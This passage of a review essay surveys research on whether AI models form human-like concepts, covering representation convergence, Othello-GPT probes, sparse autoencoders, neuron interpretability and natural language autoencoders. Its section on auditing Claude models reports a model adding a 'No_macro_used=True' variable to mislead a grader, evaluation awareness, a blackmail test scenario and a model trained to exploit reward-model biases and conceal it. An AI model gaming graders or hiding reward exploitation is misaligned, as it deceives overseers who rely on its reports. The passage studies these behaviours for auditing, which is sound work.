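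Several later papers dispute what this evidence shows. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger models can score higher on many similarity measures even if their representations are unrelated. One cause is width, because some measures give fairly high scores by chance when each activation has thousands of numbers and only 1,024 items are compared. The other is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 30-layer models have 900 chances of a high score, compared with 100 for two 10-layer models.

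To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times. They took the score that only 5% of shuffled comparisons exceed as the new zero:

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold).

If the observed score is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.25, the calibrated score is 0.2. Before calibration, a common measure of global similarity rose steadily with the language model's quality (correlation 0.86). Calibration reduced that correlation to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall layout.

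*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues in reply that this comparison changes two things at once. The global measure covers the whole layout and requires distances to match, whereas the neighbour measure depends only on which items are related. So the researchers built a global measure that ignores distances. It joins all the items by the shortest possible network of links and counts how many links two models share. This kind of agreement also rose with capability after calibration. When they required the distances to match as well, agreement fell both among neighbours and in the whole network.

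Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) add in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the calibration itself may have removed the global trend, because it works on a maximum over layers. They consider global convergence an open question.

A more basic problem is that the original test used so few items. Suppose the query is a photo of a parked car. If the collection has only a handful of cars, they will be the nearest neighbours in both models because nothing else is closer. In a huge collection, the vision model's nearest neighbours can be cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model's are captions that mention the same make. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with one vision model and one language model. Agreement was 0.135 with 1,024 items but only 0.008 with 15 million. The lower figure amounts to about one shared neighbour for every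 twelve queries, which is still far above chance but shows very little agreement about detail.

Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept agreeing as the collection grew, so its larger size doesn't fully explain the drop. Agreement between vision and language stayed stable when the researchers let the number of neighbours grow to 1% of the collection. The models agree about broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. Koepke and colleagues also found that the improvement with better language models levels off among recent ones.

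Philosophers have objected to the inference that models agree because their concepts reflect reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models share structure but argues that there is no good reason to add a "Platonic" reality behind it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the agreement may be spurious correlation. The shuffling test makes it unlikely that the shared neighbours are due to chance, but it can't show what the shared structure represents. Even if models converge on one set of concepts, those concepts may differ from human ones.

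### Activations that predict human judgements

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a close match between a language model's activations and human judgements. They gave LLaMA3-70B a description, such as "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky", and had it supply the word. Each description followed one or more examples of other descriptions with their words. The model gave exactly the right word 80% of the time with one example and 89% with 24. The researchers saved the activation that the model formed from each description. Using descriptions avoids the ambiguity of single words like "bat", which could mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment.

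They then used these activations to predict human judgements about objects. To find the odd one out of three objects, for instance, they calculated which two activations were most similar and picked the third. They compared the results with those from FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

| Test | LLaMA3-70B | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of word pairs (correlation with human ratings) | 0.78 | 0.46 |
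| Odd one out of three objects (agreement with people's choices) | 52% | 43% |
| Category of an object, such as animal or food | 91% | 78% |

People don't always agree on the odd one out, so no method could be expected to predict more than about 68% of their choices. Random guessing would predict 33%. The model's errors were most common where people seemed to rely on colour or texture.

The activations also predicted where objects fall on particular scales, such as how fast an animal is. Across 52 combinations of a category and a property, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82, compared with a correlation of 0.95 between the ratings from two halves of the human raters. The weakest result was for the age of clothing.

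Xu and colleagues also used brain scans of people looking at pictures of objects. A linear model predicted activity in many parts of the visual system from LLaMA3-70B's activations for descriptions of the same objects. It worked especially well in regions that respond to categories such as faces, places and bodies. In early visual areas, a representation derived from human similarity judgements explained additional activity that LLaMA3-70B's activations did not. These areas process simpler visual information, so this result is consistent with LLaMA3-70B's difficulty with colour and texture.

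This is good evidence that a language model can form representations that resemble human concepts of everyday objects. The set-up was favourable, though, because each description told the model a lot about the object, and the examples encouraged it to identify a concept. Xu and colleagues caution that models may not use these representations when they generate ordinary text.

### The same categories, with different members at the centre

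Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, used data from classic psychology studies on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. People in these studies had rated how typical each item was of its category. For example, a robin is a very typical bird, and a bat is a poor example of one. The researchers took activations for the items from more than 40 models and grouped them with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

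Adjusted mutual information measured how well the models' groupings matched human categories, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning identical groupings. On average, the models reached about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as well as or better than models a hundred times its size. So broad human categories were recoverable from every model, and larger models didn't necessarily match them better.

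The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how similar each item's vector was to its category's vector, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the results with the human ratings. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models, and the best result they report for BERT was 0.38. The layers that separated categories best tended to reflect typicality worse, so the choice of layer affects how humanlike a model appears.

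The researchers' explanation is that models compress information more aggressively than people do. They give each way of grouping the items a cost,

cost = information that the group gives about the item + average squared distance of items from their group's centre,

and found that the models' groups cost less than the human categories. But this part of the argument is weak. The distances are those between the models' vectors, and k-means picks groups precisely to make such distances small. Human categories would probably cost more on this measure even if people compressed information just as aggressively. The typicality result doesn't depend on the formula, so it stands up better, though similarity to a single word like "bird" is a crude way to measure typicality.

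A model's category of birds can include the same animals as people's without matching their judgments of which birds are typical. So if a bird probe gives a robin 0.99 and a penguin 0.80, we can't assume that the difference reflects those judgments.

### Abstract concepts and emotions

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) found a large mismatch between language models and people on abstract concepts such as justice and theory, even though these concepts have no shape or colour and the models learn from words. The researchers gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns, repeating an experiment in which people had listed whatever came to mind for such nouns. For "art", someone might list a painting, a feeling of awe or a concert. The researchers sorted the answers into four types: senses and movement, inner states and emotions, social matters, and word associations.

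For each type, they tested whether the nouns that drew many such answers from people also drew many from the model. The best model's correlation with people averaged 0.38 over the four types, whereas two separate groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The original study was in German and the models worked from English translations, which may explain some of the gap. But a second experiment with other words and types gave nearly the same result, 0.37 against 0.92.

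Models gave more word associations than people did and fewer answers about inner states. They also resembled one another much more than they resembled people, and larger models weren't reliably more similar to people. Another AI model sorted most of the answers, but when two of the researchers sorted a sample by hand, the average correlation changed by only 0.014.

*Too Categorical to be Human* reports a related pattern for emotions. Its researchers wrote roughly five everyday scenarios for each of 15 emotions and had GPT-4o add more. After people checked and edited the scenarios, there were 270. The researchers asked eight models and 72 people in the United States to imagine being in a scenario and feeling the emotion it was meant to evoke, then rate it on 17 scales, such as how pleasant it was and how much effort it took.

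The models' ratings and the human ratings had a broadly similar structure. But the models' ratings for a given emotion, such as guilt, varied less between scenarios than the human ratings did, and they differed more between emotions. A simple classifier could identify the emotion from a model's ratings with an F1 score of 0.63 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect, compared with only 0.26 from the human ratings.

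The models' judgments were also more consistent with each other than people's were. When the researchers asked which scales best distinguish two emotions, the average correlation between the models' answers and their own ratings was as high as 0.55, compared with 0.06 for people. People don't seem to know which of these 17 scales set their emotions apart.

The human data mix ratings from different people, about four per scenario, whereas each model rated every scenario itself. This difference could make human emotions look less distinct, but the researchers report that their results hold up when they control for sampling noise in the human data. For a given emotion, the models also agreed with one another more than random groups of people did, which again suggests that the models share a way of representing emotions that differs from the human one.

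### Why the results differ

Xu and Shani and their colleagues compared models' activations with human judgements, while the studies of abstract nouns and emotions compared models' answers. An answer depends on the model's concept, but also on how the model interprets the question and chooses among possible replies. Developers also usually train models further to reply in a certain style. Chlapanis and colleagues tested a few models without this extra training and found them moderately closer to people, although these models still gave too many word associations.

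How closely models match people depends at least as much on the kind of question. Chlapanis and colleagues also had the 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly a word relates to emotion or to touch. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, compared with about 0.87 for people. On the 93 nouns that appeared in both experiments, models reached 78% of the human level when they rated words and 32% when they listed associations. Models can evidently identify that a word relates strongly to emotion, but they don't mention this as people do when they answer freely.

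To see whether the activations of two small Gemma 3 models contain this information, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits an activation into a sum of many learned features. For most scales they found a feature that correlated with the human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8, in some cases more closely than the model's own ratings did. These correlations are somewhat inflated, because each is for the best feature out of many candidates. Still, the free associations don't show that the models lack these concepts.

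The other main reason is that some tests need only broad categories. Anyone who can tell tools from birds can pick the odd one out of a hammer, a robin and a sparrow. Doing the same for a robin, a penguin and a sparrow requires knowing how birds differ. This may be why the same LLaMA3-70B activations did so well at assigning categories but fell well short of the human limit at picking the odd one out. Likewise, the agreement between vision and language models appeared reasonably good in a small collection but almost disappeared in a large one.

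When a study reports that a model's concepts are "human-like", it helps to ask how fine the distinctions were. Many models closely match humans on broad categories of everyday things, but most of the evidence points to a mismatch on typicality, free associations with abstract words, and the variety within an emotion.

### What training on human text explains

A match between the concepts of language models and people is weaker evidence for natural abstraction than it may seem, because people wrote the models' training text using their own categories. A model that learns which words occur together will learn that robins, nests and feathers belong together, whether or not the concept of a bird reflects a natural division in the world. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* mentions the possibility that learning a human language means learning the concepts it contains.

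The results of Shani and colleagues partly support this. Word2Vec and GloVe, two old and simple methods that learn from nearby words, matched human categories about as well as many modern language models did. Broad categories seem to be so evident in text that almost any method will find them.

Systems that haven't learned from human text are a better test. The Othello network was trained only on lists of moves, yet its "mine" and "yours" are concepts people easily understand. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) examines networks that learn to predict the same environment and finds evidence that they converge, with limits that depend on the architecture. Vision models trained only on images also share broad categories with language models, but the images are mostly photographs of things people thought worth photographing. Huh and colleagues also warn that researchers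 in AI often try to imitate human abilities, so AI systems may converge on human-like concepts even if other kinds are possible.

Gaps in human text can also help to explain some of the mismatches. Writers rarely mention what every reader can see or feel, so text may contain little about the texture of a peach or the bodily side of shame. That would fit the trouble with colour and texture, and the shortage of answers about inner states. Xu and colleagues note that people who are blind from birth learn about colour mainly by inference and know different things about it from sighted people. Models can still learn the broad arrangement of colours from text, since Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that language models place colours in roughly the same layout as human perception does. But a model could know that orange lies between red and yellow without knowing which things look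 orange.

The sharp boundaries between emotions come only partly from ordinary text. The researchers followed one model, Olmo 3 7B, through its training. After the first stage, on internet text, its ratings already varied less within each emotion than people's did, but the emotions were closer together than they are for people. They moved apart mainly in the next stage, on data heavy in reasoning. Later training to make the model a better assistant changed little. We can't tell from one model how general this is, but it suggests that developers' choices affect how human a model's concepts are.

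None of these studies tests Yudkowsky's main worry, which is about more capable systems and concepts like human values. They tested only concepts that people already have words for. The match seems worse for emotions and abstract nouns than for animals and furniture, as he would predict, but the studies of emotions and abstract nouns mostly compared answers, while those of objects compared activations. A fair test would use the same method for both and include concepts that a model has and people lack.

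## How can concepts be found that no human has named?

To find concepts that people have no words for, researchers need either a good guess about what to look for or a method that doesn't need one. The guess can matter a lot, as it did with the Othello network, which represented stones as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white.

### How the labels decided the Othello result

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only a sequence of squares, such as E3, with no information about colours, flips or the existence of a board. Its top prediction for the next move was legal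 99.99% of the time. The figure was still 99.98% when the researchers left every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, so the model hadn't simply memorised games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of the squares at every layer, not much better than the 27% error they got on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes reduced the error to 1.7%. They concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

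Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the network and changed the labels, so that a disc counted as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move. These are the errors at the best layer in their comparison:

| Probe | Categories | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 1.3% |
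| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

A little arithmetic explains the difference. Let *s* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. Then

colour = *s* × *t*,

where +1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can only form a weighted sum of *s* and *t*, which can't reproduce their product, so it can do little better than guess at colours. About 53% of squares are empty over the course of a game, and the network represents emptiness linearly. A probe that got all the empty squares right and half of the others would have an error of 47% ÷ 2, or 23.5%, which is close to the 25% in the table. The nonlinear probe could multiply *s* by *t*, so it succeeded, but it may have been doing a conversion that the network itself never does.

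*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for a legal move in Othello depend only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's. A network that uses those categories can apply one rule for both players, though black and white seem more natural to somebody watching the board.

Nanda and colleagues also unexpectedly found a linear representation of which discs the latest move had flipped. They found, too, that Othello-GPT's representation of the board doesn't fully explain its move predictions. Late in a game, the model often arrived at the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its board representation became correct. It may have a shortcut for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves.

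In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar features of the board. The board representation therefore doesn't seem to be specific to one network.

### Chess lessons and new words

"Mine" and "yours" are familiar concepts that a person might have thought of without studying the network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that even experts lacked. They studied AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without human supervision, and became stronger than any person. The researchers extracted new concepts from it and chose chess positions as prototypes of each. Four top grandmasters then got better at solving these positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that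 AlphaZero may have knowledge that people lack but can learn.

Nobody had to put the concepts into words for this to work. However, only four players took part, and getting better at a set of positions doesn't show that a player has acquired AlphaZero's concept, because a narrower rule of thumb might work just as well on those positions. Chess also makes such lessons unusually easy to check because some moves are better than others, whereas most concepts in a language model have no similar measure of success.

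A language model has a different advantage because it can write about its concepts if researchers have some way to refer to them. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that this calls for new words. They and Oyvind Tafjord put the idea into practice in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*. The researchers add a new token, written here as "~concept", and collect answers that share some quality. They train only the list of numbers that the model looks up for this token, until a request for "a ~concept answer" produces answers of that kind. Then they ask the model what the new word means.

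In an early experiment, the training answers for ~concept were all terse single sentences. When the researchers asked Google's Gemma-3-4B for synonyms of ~concept, its list included "lack". They took this for a failure, but when they asked the model for a tiramisu recipe and added "Give me a lack answer," the reply included "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Explicitly asking for a single-sentence answer didn't produce the same terse tone. The "lack" request also worked to some extent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. The researchers call such words *machine-only synonyms*.

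*Plug-in evaluation* means replacing the new word with a description and checking whether the model behaves the same way. It shows whether the description works on the model, but not whether a person would understand it. Few people would guess that "a lack answer" means a terse one. The longer descriptions are easier to read but can be imprecise. For a word trained on incorrect answers, Gemma wrote of "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt" and, on another attempt, of truncated sentences and missing words. Both descriptions leave out the fact that the answers are wrong.

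People also have to collect the examples, so they must be able to recognise the concept, even if they can't describe it.

### Learning a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs neither labels nor chosen examples. Researchers train it on activations from a large amount of ordinary text, and it learns to rewrite each activation *h* as a sum,

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

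Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a direction of length 1 from a learned dictionary, and each *f* is a strength that is either positive or zero. This is the weighted sum from the linear representation hypothesis, except that nobody has decided in advance what the directions stand for. The dictionary often has tens of thousands of entries or more. In the standard version, training minimises

squared distance between *h* and the sum + λ × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …).

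The first part makes the sum accurate. The second penalises large strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. Researchers hope that if only a few features are active on any one token, each will stand for one concept.

The features come without names, so someone has to read the passages on which a feature is most active and work out what they have in common. An SAE can have millions of features, which is too many to label by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents a system in which language models write the descriptions and score how well they fit.

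The objective rewards short sums, but these don't always consist of sensible concepts. Suppose that *France* and *Paris* are directions at right angles, and that a text about Paris contains one unit of each. With a separate feature for each direction, the strengths add up to 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them gives the same activation with a strength of √2, or about 1.41, so training favours the combined feature. The *France* feature then stays at zero on texts about Paris, and anyone who uses it to detect France will miss them. Researchers call this *feature absorption*.

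Larger dictionaries also tend to replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, which is called *feature splitting*. A feature for *France*, for example, might become separate features for French food, French law and French football. This makes it hard to tell from an SAE whether the model has one concept of France or many, because the number of France features depends partly on how many entries the researchers allowed.

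Barez and colleagues list both problems among the failure modes of SAEs, along with instability between training runs. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose measured this instability by training SAEs with 131,000 features on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Only about 30% of the features were shared between runs. If a feature appears in one run but not in the next, it's hard to argue that it is simply part of the model's ontology.

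SAEs also leave out information. In a 2024 comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq estimated that replacing the activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstructions usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This was a rough extrapolation about the SAEs of the time, but it means that a reconstruction can look accurate and still lack much of the information the model needs.

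In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes built on SAE features with probes built on plain activations across 113 datasets. The SAE probes did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage. One would expect an advantage if SAE features were close to the model's real concepts, especially when labelled examples are scarce or unreliable. There is therefore little reason to train an SAE to probe for a concept that people can already name and label. A better reason to use one is that it can suggest concepts nobody thought to label.

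### Are neurons readable after all?

Neurons would make a more stable set of units than SAE features, because they are part of the model. Each neuron in an MLP computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number to the residual stream. Researchers had largely given up on reading neurons one by one, since each seemed to respond to unrelated things. In autumn 2026, several of them argued that giving up had been a mistake.

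Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire had helped make the case against looking for concepts in individual neurons. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found an image network that seemed to store a car feature in a set of dog neurons, which became a standard example of superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, he writes that they misinterpreted it, because no later neuron uses that combination. He now thinks that most neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts developed in small steps that each make sense. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

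A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate *pole*. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job and how many weak activations one includes.

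In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) gave more detailed evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. They set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every token. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%.

They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could do three things:

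- It distinguished passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.
- It predicted the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, measured against the most that could be undone.
- It wrote text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

A broad idea of what the neuron does is enough to distinguish passages about Colorado from random text, so the 95% doesn't show that the description is precise. The other two tests are harder to pass with a vague description.

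*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) separates what makes a neuron fire from what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about both John the Ripper, a tool for cracking passwords, and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds the name "John", which explains a combination that would otherwise look arbitrary. An earlier automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

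Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to read what neurons add, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although the neurons involved generally represent something related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

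Critics responded within weeks. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has many more neurons in total. Explaining a single answer might take far fewer, but a model could still be very hard to understand even if every one of its neurons were readable.

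In the same post, inneratom-ai also questions how far the original result extends. Tigges and colleagues left out a shared expert that processes every token. With it included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. In two other models with experts, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model had already sorted the tokens, but warns that this may not hold for the model Goodfire tested.

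testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results depend on which texts the researchers used. The post suggests trying gibberish, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes a simple standard, which is that an explanation should be more informative about the model's behaviour than just reading the prompt.

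People seem to have given up on neurons too early, and many strong activations seem to have a sensible short description. It's still unclear how to interpret the neurons that nobody can describe. They might be poorly formed, or represent concepts that people have no words for. Cammarata's 2 to 4% could include both kinds.

### Turning activations into prose

A label for an SAE feature or a neuron is usually short, and somebody has to infer it from many examples. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that describes a single activation in several sentences of English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study:

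- The *activation verbalizer* receives one activation in place of an ordinary token and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
- The *activation reconstructor* receives only the explanation and tries to recover the original activation from it.

Training minimises the average squared distance between the original activation *h* and the reconstruction *ĥ*. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer writes explanations of an activation, and reinforcement learning makes those that lead to better reconstructions more likely. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the unexplained variance, the measure used for encoding probes. The NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, leaving 20 to 40% of the variance unexplained.

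This objective doesn't require the explanations to be true or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to read a passage and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end. This kept the explanations in English, but their style and some of their content began as Claude's guesses about what goes on inside another model. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

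To check whether the explanations contained a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. The researchers also tried five tasks where they knew something the activation should contain. Performance on all five improved during training, though sometimes only a little. On one classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%.

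The explanations contain many false statements, and training didn't make these less common. For example, the NLA's explanation for a passage about Korean historical records included a mention of a source that wasn't in the passage. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. The researchers therefore read the explanations for recurring themes. But they could only check claims about the text, so it's unclear whether these patterns also hold for claims about what the model is doing.

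The researchers tested a few such claims by editing the explanation. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to continue a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, along with related words, then turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. So the explanation had identified something that affects the output, though not the whole plan.

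Natural language autoencoders produce text from which a trained model can partly reconstruct an activation. Anthropic's introduction for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method less cautiously, as turning Claude's thoughts into text. How much of that text reflects Claude's own reasoning has to be tested case by case.

### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one case, Russian appeared in the explanations even before the word "vodka" in the prompt, which might have suggested the language. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected a fault in the training data, and later found examples in which somebody had translated the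 prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

In another case, the user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool, and a separate method based on SAE features also found signs of the earlier calculation. The explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

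Auditors also want to know whether a model recognises that it is being tested, since it might then behave better than it would in real use. For each transcript of a test, the researchers took explanations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses and checked whether any referred to an evaluation. In 10 of 16 sets of tests, they found such references for more than 5% of transcripts. In 7 of those 10 sets, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. By comparison, they found references for 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic employees' ordinary coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

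There is no direct way to check what the model believed, so the researchers made changes that should affect the result, such as rewriting test prompts to look more like real requests. References to evaluations then became less common or stayed the same. This supports using the method to compare tests, but the percentages aren't estimates of how strongly the model suspects a test. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than a simple check of the model's written output, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage.

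An audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a more worrying case. In a training transcript, the model was told not to use macros, but it used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The explanations described this as a way to mislead the grader, a purpose the model hadn't mentioned in its output.

In the hardest test, AI agents had to find out why a model behaved oddly. The answer was already known, because an earlier team had trained the behaviour into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. That team first trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of the systems that score AI answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. With an NLA, some agents found the reason without seeing any of the model's training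 data. SAEs trained on general text didn't reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that links it to the other oddities.

This is a good result for finding hidden behaviour, but it's ambiguous as evidence about reading activations. The verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so it had also been trained on text about the Oxford study. It could have detected only something about chocolate in the activation and added the study from its own training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn more generally that a verbalizer may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. The choice of layer also mattered, since an NLA for a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the idea behind them.

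NLAs also generate hundreds of tokens to explain each activation. This makes it impractical to run them on every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens, so an auditor has to choose which tokens to examine.

### When more than one description fits

In Othello-GPT, descriptions of the discs by colour and by ownership both pass a seemingly demanding test. The test is to edit the network's activations as if one disc had changed colour, then compare its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Li and colleagues made the edit with their nonlinear black-and-white probe, and Nanda and colleagues did so by adding a "mine" or "yours" direction. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position with the first method and 0.10 with the second, compared with 2.7 without an edit.

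So researchers could control the network almost equally well with either description. The two agree about every board, because each can be converted into the other given whose turn it is. The case for "mine" and "yours" is instead that the edit takes a single addition rather than repeated small adjustments, and that some of the network's attention heads attend only to the player's own moves or only to the opponent's.

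Nanda and colleagues also imagine a network that calculates the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron that outputs the square of the distance between them. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. Since Newton's formula uses the square, squared distance may be the more natural concept for the network, even though people usually think in terms of distance.

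Statisticians call a description *identifiable* if enough data of a given kind would distinguish it from the alternatives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability researchers pay too little attention to identifiability. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard methods of the time found brain activity that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. Probes, SAEs and even causal methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives.

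The Russian replies show why it matters to consider alternative explanations. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. But the model may have represented only that it should reply in Russian, and the verbalizer may have added the claim about the user to explain this. Both descriptions predict early mentions of Russian, and both fit the faulty training data. To test which is right, one could ask the model where the user is probably from and require an answer in English. If the model represented only the language of the reply, its guess shouldn't lean towards Russia.

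A description can also fit loosely because English has no good words for the concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model can't put some of its information into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it. Methods that produce English would then work worst on the concepts furthest from human ones. Teaching by example, as Schut and colleagues did with chess positions, avoids the need for words, but examples can fit several concepts too. The terse answers used to teach "~concept" fit "short", "blunt" and "one sentence long" equally well, and only a recipe for tiramisu showed that the model had learned something more specific than "one sentence long".

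## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe can decode a concept that the model doesn't use, as might happen with *France* in the Eiffel Tower sentence. To find out whether a concept matters to an answer, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the answer changes.

### Why a model carries information it doesn't use

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Both main verbs in every training pair were in the past tense, so the task gave the networks no reason to keep track of tense. Probes could still tell past from present in these networks' activations with 78 to 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Probes scored about the same on networks trained on a mixture of tenses.

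Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When similar networks started from random vectors, the probes were only 60 to 63% accurate.

A transformer can also carry information left over from earlier processing, as Barez and colleagues point out. Its layers add to the residual stream without clearing it, so a concept that the model used in layer 5 may still be decodable in layer 25. A probe may also read a concept that is only correlated with what the model uses. Suppose a model adjusts its tone to how formal a message is. If older people write more formally, a probe for the writer's age could be accurate even though the model doesn't use age.

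### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a test: remove the concept from the activations and see whether the model gets worse at its task. They studied BERT, which predicts the words in a sentence. To test whether it uses parts of speech, such as noun and verb, they

1. trained a linear probe to predict each word's part of speech from BERT's final activation for that word;
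2. removed the directions that the probe relied on;
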